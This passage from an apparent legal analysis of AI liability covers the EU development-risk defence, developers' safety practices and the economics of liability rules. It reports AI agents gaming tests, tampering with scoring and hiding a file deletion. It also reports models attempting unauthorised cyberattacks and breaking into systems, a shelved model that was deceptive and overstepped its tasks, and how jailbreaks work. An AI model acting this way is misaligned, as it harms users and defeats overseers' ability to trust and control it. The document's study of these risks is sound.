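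A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. According to *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, breaches of the AI Act could trigger this presumption. That is harder to argue when a frontier developer breaches its duty to evaluate its models, because the duty governs the company's conduct and the presumption applies only if the product itself breaks the rules.

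The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The recitals give machine learning as an example and note that national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive also avoids a problem in the earlier spending example, where a negligence claimant could show only a 25 percent chance that the last $280 million of safety spending would have prevented the disaster. Under the directive, the claimant has to connect the harm to a defect in the model, without having to prove what extra spending would have achieved.

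The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It always has the burden of proving that a defect was undiscoverable, and disclosure makes that harder too. If its test logs show that an employee had noticed the weakness, the defence should fail even if nobody outside the company knew, because the defect was evidently discoverable.

### Which countries keep the defence

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, on most points, national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive. The development-risk defence is an exception. The Commission's 2022 draft would have stopped countries from excluding the defence, but the member states' governments wanted to keep that option, and Article 18 of the final text preserves it.

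A country can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also create a new one, but only if the exclusion is limited to specific categories of product, serves the public interest and is proportionate. It must then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion from the Commission.

Many governments were slow to pass their laws. In June 2026, Jones Day found that only Hungary had done so. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, listed nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular industries.

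| Country | Position on the defence |
|---|---|
| Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Keep it, in some cases with exceptions |
| Germany | Keeps it; the 2025 draft made an exception for genetic engineering |
| Finland | The draft law excludes it for all products |
| Luxembourg | Excluded it for all products under the old directive, and can continue if it notifies the Commission in time |
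| Spain | Excluded it for medicines and food under the old directive, and can continue on the same condition |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of the country's product liability law since 1989. The exception for genetic engineering comes from the draft described in CMS's *Transposition Time*. Januschewsky reports that consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November, and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

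In Finland, a government working group proposed to keep excluding the defence. Lääketeollisuus ry (2026), the Finnish drug industry's association, objected to this. It argued that the defence was justified and pointed out that the directive already widens manufacturers' liability in other ways, including through the new presumptions.

If an unknowable defect in one model caused blackouts in Helsinki and Hamburg, the Finnish victims could win under the proposed law while the German ones could lose. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences between national laws may encourage claimants to shop for the most favourable court.

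Any country could also use Article 18 to exclude the defence for frontier models alone. Public security is one of the recognised reasons for an exclusion, and the category would be narrow. Izquierdo Grau thought it essential for countries to be able to exclude the defence for AI, although he worried that this would lead to unequal treatment across Europe.

### A jailbreak published before release

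A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Suppose a researcher publishes one in March, the developer releases its model in May without blocking the method, and the grid attacker uses it in June. If a court finds the model defective, the defence should fail, because the weakness could be discovered from accessible knowledge, even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

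Small changes to the facts can alter the result.

| What happened | Should the defence succeed? |
|---|---|
| The researcher had tried the method only on other companies' models | No, because the developer could have tried it on its own |
| The paper came out after release but before the attack, and the developer hosts the model | No, because the developer still had control |
| The paper came out after release, and the attacker used a downloaded copy that the developer could no longer update | Yes, if nobody could have found the method before the developer lost control |
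| The attacker secretly invented a new version of a familiar trick | Probably not, on Burton's reading |
| The attacker secretly invented a new kind of jailbreak that existing research could not have led anyone to | Yes |

The rule is harsh on a developer if the attack comes the day after publication. Article 11 allows no time to react, so any leniency would have to come from the test for a defect. Under that test, a court might decide that the public has no right to expect a repair within hours.

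Izquierdo Grau would restrict the defence even further. Writing about the 2022 draft, he finds it hard to think of a vulnerability that a company could not have detected or foreseen, since it can consult a European database of vulnerabilities and update its products. He concludes that a manufacturer cannot use the defence while a digital product remains under its control.

This goes too far. A database lists weaknesses that people have already reported, so it helps little against a new kind of attack. Both the draft and the final directive also mention the period of control in the defence itself, which would make no sense if having control ruled out the defence.

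### A capability nobody had drawn out

Suppose instead that the developer runs the fixed exercises, sees nothing alarming and releases the model. Four months later an attacker connects it to ordinary security software, and the model proves able to take over a power grid's controls, which nobody had seen it do before.

That is not enough for the defence, because the developer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the capability. If a kind of cyber range that already existed would have revealed it, the defence should fail.

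The cost of finding a defect makes no difference to this defence, which is the clearest contrast with reasonable care. In the earlier spending example, reasonable care did not require the last $280 million of precautions against a $10 billion disaster. Suppose those precautions included a test that would have found the defect. The developer was not negligent in not paying for the test, but it still owes damages because the defect was discoverable.

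If the capability appears only with a technique invented later, the defence should succeed for any harm that occurs before the invention. After that, a developer that hosts the model would need to test it again.

A rival's private range is a harder case. If only the rival's secret method could have revealed the danger, the knowledge was probably not accessible. But the developer should first have to show that skilled people using published methods would have missed it. It could do this by keeping a copy of the model and paying independent experts to repeat the best tests available at the time. If they found nothing, that would be good evidence. A developer that had deleted the model or its test records would have trouble proving this.

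Burton's decision creates a further problem for the developer, because the whole industry knows that models sometimes have abilities that tests miss. If such general knowledge ruled out the defence, no AI developer could ever use it, although the directive does not exclude software from it. The doctors in the blood case knew much more, including what disease the blood might carry and how patients would catch it. A court should require similarly specific knowledge about AI, such as evidence that models of this strength can attack industrial control systems.

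By late 2026 that evidence existed, since Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated industrial attack. A developer whose equally capable model caused a blackout in a city could hardly claim that nobody knew of the risk. It would have a better argument if the harm happened in a way that no researcher had described.

### Unpredictable behaviour of a known kind

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to free up space on his home computer, and it deletes family photographs that he had not backed up. Nobody could have predicted that particular deletion, and the agent might handle the same request properly the next thousand times. But developers know that agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts.

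The defence should fail when an AI system takes one bad action among thousands. Such an action is like one contaminated bag of blood, because the type of risk is known even though nobody can tell when it will occur. The new directive supports this result with a recital under which a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is still liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

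Izquierdo Grau agrees, for two reasons. The first is that unpredictability is a risk in any product that contains AI, so it cannot be an unknown risk. The second is that an AI system is less unpredictable than it seems. A self-driving car, for example, bases its decisions on the experience of every car in its fleet. The first reason is enough, though the second applies poorly to a general-purpose agent, which people use for tasks that its developer never imagined.

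He reports that most scholars who have considered the question would make producers bear this risk. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, writing about automated vehicles, are more favourable to manufacturers. They expect the defence to play a "key role", especially when an inadequate learning algorithm causes an avoidable accident, although they accept that its requirements are very high. Izquierdo Grau answers that they conflate two questions, whether the algorithm was defective and whether anyone could have discovered the defect. He is right. An algorithm that fails to avoid an accident may well be defective, but its manufacturer still has to prove that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

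He concludes more broadly that the defence will continue to apply mainly to medicines and food, because it fits AI so poorly. That is plausible for familiar types of jailbreak and for erratic agents. It is less convincing for new capabilities, where a frontier developer may be in much the same position as a drug company whose product has an effect no scientist has seen before.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

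Since the product liability directive does not compensate companies, the hospital would have to sue for its own losses under national law and would usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

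The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's rules. In France, according to Bird & Bird, judges may infer fault or causation from consistent circumstantial evidence, including a breach of the AI Act, and a professional who controls an AI system may be liable for harm the system causes.

The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems, revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as the maker of an exploding phone charger, including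 for harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview from the same month, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names the conservative Axel Voss among the members who think the incidents exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

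The Act lets officials fine a developer, but it does not harmonise the rules on compensating victims, so Kokalari's answer addresses only part of the complaint. Van Sparrentak is also right about a gap around testing, because under Article 11 a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence may cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before release. Most victims of such an attack would also be companies, which cannot use the directive. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help these companies gather evidence, but it would not make AI developers liable in the way a charger's manufacturer is, because victims would generally still have to prove fault.

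## What AI developers do now, measured against each standard

A court trying to establish industry custom in December 2026 could examine frontier developers one by one, because there are so few. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. They differ more in what they let outsiders check, how well their safeguards work, and what would make them hold a model back.

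### Which precautions are customary

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the clearest industry custom. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. California now requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, so a large developer that ran no tests would probably break the law as well as depart from custom.

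The companies don't all set thresholds for the same dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest models, assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic must still consider cyberattacks because it signed the EU code, but a hospital suing over a blackout would find a specific promise about dangerous hacking models only in OpenAI's framework.

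Much of the content of these safety reports is routine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips the many items that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look as expected. A court could find those items more useful than he does, because they show what a careful developer normally records.

Cyber ranges are also becoming harder to dismiss as one rival's experiment. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke through it. The developer in the grid case could still say that most companies don't build their own ranges, but could not claim that nobody tests frontier models on realistic ones.

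At least four of the five companies have cooperated with outside testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by the independent evaluator METR in early 2026, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

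Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

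Security for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to compare because companies keep the details secret. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes encrypting saved copies of the model and isolating its development more strictly. Anthropic's current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state has compromised. Probably nobody can stop the strongest attackers, and Anthropic cites a study in which the research institute RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

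Several companies use filters to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a newer precaution, an automated system that searches for ways past those filters. Anthropic wanted the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It declared the goal met in October 2026.

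The conditions for delaying a release vary most. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

The other three companies set different conditions in frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind promised to review the safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level before launching it. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. One of xAI's criteria for releasing a model was that it lied in fewer than half of its answers on a test of honesty. Having a written condition is customary, but these conditions have little else in common.

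| Precaution | Who uses it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | All five | Custom |
| Cooperation with outside testers | At least four | Custom |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Anthropic | State of the art |
| Filters against chemical and biological misuse | Several | Probably best practice |
| Automated jailbreak search that matches a bug bounty | Anthropic | State of the art |
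| Weight security against ordinary criminals | Several, to differing degrees | Custom in some form |
| Weight security against the strongest states | Probably nobody | Beyond the state of the art |
| Written conditions for delaying a release | All five, with different conditions | Custom only in having some |

Under the EU code, a single company can advance the state of the art, so other signatories may soon have to explain why they have no embedded evaluators. An American court would be more likely to ask what such evaluators cost and what they have found.

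Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two sets of promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that sometimes go beyond them. Anthropic likewise has a separate document for complying with California's law, which penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks. Separating the documents may keep the more ambitious promises outside that law, but the hospital's lawyers could still show both documents to the jury in a negligence case.

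### What the Gray Swan results prove

Test results can show whether a company's precautions worked. On 1 December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on frontier models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times by Gray Swan. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

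| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

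In a product liability case, that gap would help a plaintiff show that a safer design was feasible. The best comparison for Gemini 3.8 Flash may be Google's Gemini 4 Neon, since Google had access to its own methods. But Flash is older and belongs to a line of faster, cheaper models, so Google could argue that the newer training methods did not exist when it released Flash, or that customers would not see a more expensive model as a substitute.

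The gap is weaker evidence of negligence, because a company can work hard on a problem and still get a bad result. A jury would need to know what Google's own tests had found, what it had tried and what a fix would have cost. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies a precaution that takes very little effort, warning the agent in its instructions not to cheat, and tests whether a warning can prevent tricks that the warning does not mention. A developer could hardly justify leaving out a few sentences that would stop most of the cheating, but it would have a better argument about cost if only retraining the model would work.

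The results also affect what a developer ought to know. Before December, xAI might have argued that it did not know its agents cheated in half of these runs. That argument will no longer work if it keeps selling the model unchanged.

A low score does not prove that a developer was careful. Other tests rank the models differently. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the models in the 6.2 release, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the test measured what the model would try, not what customers could make it do.

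Gray Swan's result may not apply to agents that work in teams either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent did. A developer that sells agents for teamwork should therefore test them in teams.

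Google or xAI might also question Gray Swan's independence, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. A defendant would probably do better to argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. Deleting a colleague's file is very different from blacking out a city, so a court could infer little about the risk of a blackout from a low rate of file deletion.

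### Promises that depend on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this requirement with a set of plans it would follow whatever other companies did, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

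Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often did not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

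The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He expected the new policy to have some influence on the company, but saw flexibility as its basic principle. He also reported a harsher view, that outsiders should now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments.

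The current policy still commits Anthropic to act in three situations. Two depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Closest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | Germany's formula for nuclear plants |
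| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary | Best practice |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | A state-of-the-art duty limited by cost |

These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not promise to. The two commitments to delay also apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information.

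The gap may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

Anthropic is right that a careful company's pause could do little good if its rivals overtook it, but the events of August 2026 weaken the claim that pausing would do a company too much harm. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow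 down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A court deciding whether a short delay was reasonable can now consider OpenAI's example, though a two-week pause is little evidence of whether a company could survive a year's delay.

### How such promises could lower custom

Suppose five developers each run the cyber range for four weeks before every release. One then cuts this to a week, and the others have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. If they also cut their tests to a week, a jury that asks what most developers do will hear that they test for a week, even though no court or legislature has decided that a week is enough.

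OpenAI has had a clause of this kind since April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a decline in standards, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

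Rivals' weak safeguards can also reduce what reasonable care requires, even if a court ignores custom. In the earlier spending example, the last $280 million cut the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, which would prevent $400 million in expected harm if the disaster would cost $200 billion. If half of the attackers stopped by that spending would use a rival's model instead, it would prevent only $200 million in expected harm, less than it cost, and reasonable care would no longer require it. Each developer could make the same argument about the others, so they could all omit a precaution that would be well worth its cost if they all adopted it.

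This argument works only for harm that a rival's model would also have caused. It fails if the developer has the only model capable of the attack. It also fails when an agent causes harm its user never asked for, because a rival's weak filters would not have led that user's agent to do the same.

A state-of-the-art duty is less vulnerable to this decline, because a proven method remains the most advanced one when companies stop using it. Negligence law offers weaker protection through its rule that custom is only evidence of reasonable care.

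Clauses about competitors can sometimes help plaintiffs. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. A hospital suing Anthropic could use the analysis to show that the company knew how serious the danger was.

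Competition can also raise the industry's customary level of safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this, though a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a delayed release.

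### When best practice still leaves serious risk

Even good safeguards leave serious residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has taken its chosen precautions. Gray Swan estimates that a jailbreak attack seeking help with biological weapons has a 2.9 percent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. If each attempt had that same chance, independent of the others, an attacker would probably succeed within 24 tries. For Gemini 4 Neon, where the estimate is 6.2 percent, an attacker would probably succeed within 11. Real attempts are not independent, developers can ban suspicious users, and a successful jailbreak does not give the attacker a working weapon. But a company cannot treat a low failure rate per attempt as proof that a determined attacker will fail.

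A state-of-the-art duty alone would let the developer release such a model, while Germany's Kalkar formula would make it wait.

Under the reasonable care standard, delaying a release is another precaution a company can take. Suppose the best methods leave a 0.6 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1.2 billion. If two more months of training would halve that chance, waiting would reduce the expected loss by $600 million. A careful company should wait if the delay would cost it and its customers less than that. If no better safeguard is likely to appear in two months, waiting only postpones the risk. The company then has to compare the model's total benefit with its total risk, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

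OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised.

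This decision was separate from the delay to GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. OpenAI slowed that release because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then released the model in stages and limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Restricting access was a plausible response to that danger, but it would have been a worse one for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions can harm even a trustworthy customer.

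| Standard | Did it require OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra? |
|---|---|
| Custom | Probably not, because developers share no condition for delaying a release |
| Reasonable care | Probably, if the tests were reliable and the possible harm was serious |
| State-of-the-art duty without a limit on risk | No, if OpenAI had used the best methods available |
| EU code | Yes, if the remaining risk failed OpenAI's own criteria for systemic risk |
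| Kalkar formula | Yes, if OpenAI could not practically rule out catastrophic harm |

The case for waiting under reasonable care is strong mainly because customers lost little. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so they went without only the newer model's improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, soon after the planned date for its predecessor. OpenAI could not have been sure in September that a replacement would arrive so quickly, but it knew that the model had failed its tests and that it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

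A regulator applying the Kalkar formula might also have blocked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model still cheats in 0.8 percent of ordinary tasks. That is not a catastrophe, but the regulator would need evidence that the remaining misbehaviour could not cause one, and no current test provides it.

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and the model's deception had caused serious harm, the failed tests would have been the plaintiff's best evidence. They would show that the company knew of the danger, and its own standards would support the argument that a careful developer would have waited. If another company releases a model after similar test results, a plaintiff can point out that OpenAI withheld one, much as the cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could point to the one towing line with radios.

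## How each standard changes a developer's spending on safety

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own tests. A less cautious developer would need another reason to hold back, and the law can provide one by making harm expensive. How much the developer spends on safety depends on the legal standard, how much money it has to lose, and whether it wants to know about dangers.

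### The cheapest level of safety

The economist John Brown set out the standard model of accidents in 1973, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School later extended it. A company that spends x on safety causes an accident with probability p(x), and the accident does harm L. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × L,

and the best level of spending makes this sum as small as possible. The company, however, minimises x plus whatever it expects to pay in damages.

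*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that under strict liability, the company's costs are the same as society's, which leads it to take the best level of care. Under negligence, the company will take exactly the required care whenever that is cheaper than paying damages. Negligence therefore also leads to the best level, but only if the court has identified that level correctly.

The table compares the rules using the earlier spending example, in which the disaster would cost $10 billion. It lists the developer's total cost, which is its safety spending plus its expected damages. The figures assume that a court awards full damages whenever the developer fell short of its duty, and that the developer can pay them.

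| Safety spending | Strict liability | Reasonable care (requires $120 million) | State-of-the-art duty (requires $400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $50 million | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| $120 million | $200 million | $120 million | $200 million |
| $400 million | $460 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The developer spends $120 million on safety under all three rules. Complying with the state-of-the-art duty would cost $400 million, while breaching it costs $200 million, made up of the $120 million spent on safety and $80 million in expected damages. The developer therefore breaches the duty, which then works like strict liability. Victims get compensation they would not get under reasonable care, but safety does not improve.

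That may be a good result for a disaster of this size, since the last $280 million would prevent only $20 million in expected harm. But a legislature that wants a developer to spend the $400 million cannot rely on damages to achieve that.

If the disaster would cost $200 billion and the developer could pay for all of it, strict liability and either duty would each be enough to get the developer to spend $400 million on safety, because stopping at $120 million would leave expected damages of $1.6 billion.

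### When the developer cannot pay

Few companies could pay $200 billion in damages. A company that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and losses beyond its assets don't affect how much it chooses to spend on safety. A developer with $20 billion in assets would therefore treat a $200 billion loss the same as a $20 billion loss.

| Safety spending | Expected damages, limited to $20 billion | Total cost if compliance ends liability | Total cost under strict liability |
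|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $50 million | $400 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| $120 million | $160 million | $280 million | $280 million |
| $400 million | $120 million | $400 million | $520 million |

The developer again spends only $120 million on safety, for a total cost of $280 million, although both reasonable care and the state of the art now require $400 million. If the disaster happens, its victims bear $180 billion of the loss.

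Strict liability gives a developer less incentive to spend the last $280 million on safety. Under that rule, the spending reduces the chance of paying damages by only 0.2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the developer has at least $140 billion in assets. If meeting a duty of care ends liability, the same spending removes the entire 0.8 percent chance of paying damages, so $35 billion in assets is enough to make it worthwhile.

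That advantage depends on courts awarding full damages for any breach. A victim could show only a 25 percent chance that the last step would have prevented the disaster (see the section on negligence). If the court therefore awards nothing, a developer of any size can skip the step without liability.

In theory, limited assets can also lead a developer to spend more on safety, because any money it doesn't spend would go to victims after a disaster. Trout, whose work on insurance is discussed below, notes that this effect is small when the disaster is unlikely.

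A fine can solve the problem because the developer pays it before the disaster, while it still has money. If full compliance frees the developer from liability, a fine that is certain to be imposed and exceeds $120 million makes it spend the $400 million, since $280 million plus the fine is then more than $400 million. If compliance does not free it from liability, the fine has to exceed $240 million. The second figure usually applies, because courts tend to demand more than regulators do, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*.

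The size of the fine needed also depends on how likely it is. If officials catch only half of the developers that fall short of the standard, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover exceeds $120 million for any company with more than $4 billion in turnover, but a fine that officials have never imposed may not worry a developer much.

*Causation and Forseeability*, a survey by Ben-Shahar (2000), lists several reasons why regulation can work better than lawsuits. A company may be unable to pay the damages it owes, some victims never sue, a government may know more about a hazard than the company does, and thousands of separate lawsuits can cost more than one agency. The point about knowledge is weak for frontier AI, where the developer nearly always knows more than the government.

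### Standards that nobody can predict

The model so far assumes that the developer knows what a court or regulator will require. Calfee and Craswell (1985) dropped that assumption in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* and found that a vague standard can lead to too little or too much care.

In their model, x is the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) is the expected harm and F(x) is the chance that a court finds it liable. At the best level of risk, x*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

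[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first part is positive, because the company may escape liability and leave the extra harm to its victims. The second part is negative, because extra risk also makes the company more likely to pay for all the harm instead of none. If the first part is larger, the company is too careless, and if the second is larger, it is too careful.

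In the spending example, uncertainty about how a court will rule can lead a developer to spend too little or too much. With a $10 billion disaster, reasonable care requires $120 million, but the developer will spend only $50 million if it sees less than a 35 percent chance that a court would call that careless. With a $70 billion disaster, reasonable care still requires only $120 million, but the developer will spend $400 million if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that a court would wrongly require that much. If it spent $120 million and the court held it liable for any disaster, its expected damages would be $560 million.

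Courts could remove the second error by awarding damages only for the harm that the lack of care added. For the $70 billion disaster, that would be $140 million, which is less than the $280 million cost of the safety step. Companies could then err only by taking too little care, and Calfee and Craswell show how to correct for that. If a careless company has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, the court should multiply these smaller damages by four. Multiplying full damages by four would make companies too careful.

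At the frontier, the errors may lead developers to take too much care. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, finds that uncertainty leads to too much care when precautions are not very effective, and that courts make this worse if they treat the accident itself as evidence of fault. The last $280 million in the example goes to a precaution that is not very effective.

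Baker and Raskolnikov find that vague law hurts companies when officials are more likely to pursue the worst offenders (summarised in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). An AI Office with a few dozen safety staff will probably have to choose its targets this way. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid being among the least safe, but not to become the safest.

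Under a state-of-the-art duty, the developer must still guess which method officials will consider the most advanced. A published minimum test would reduce this guesswork more than either "reasonable care" or "state of the art."

### Whether to take the risk at all

A company can reduce accidents by being more careful or by doing less of the dangerous thing. In Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), a driver who must pay for every accident drives carefully and also skips trips that are not worth the risk, while a driver who is liable only for negligence drives carefully but has no reason to drive less.

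Courts could ask whether a driver's trip was worth making, but they rarely do. Dari Mattiacci argues in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that this is the real difference between the two categories: a precaution is care if a court examines it and activity if the court ignores it. Testing a model is clearly care, while deciding to train a more powerful one, or to run a million copies instead of a thousand, is probably activity. A court might count delaying a model as care if the model had failed its tests, but probably not if it had passed every test anyone knew how to run.

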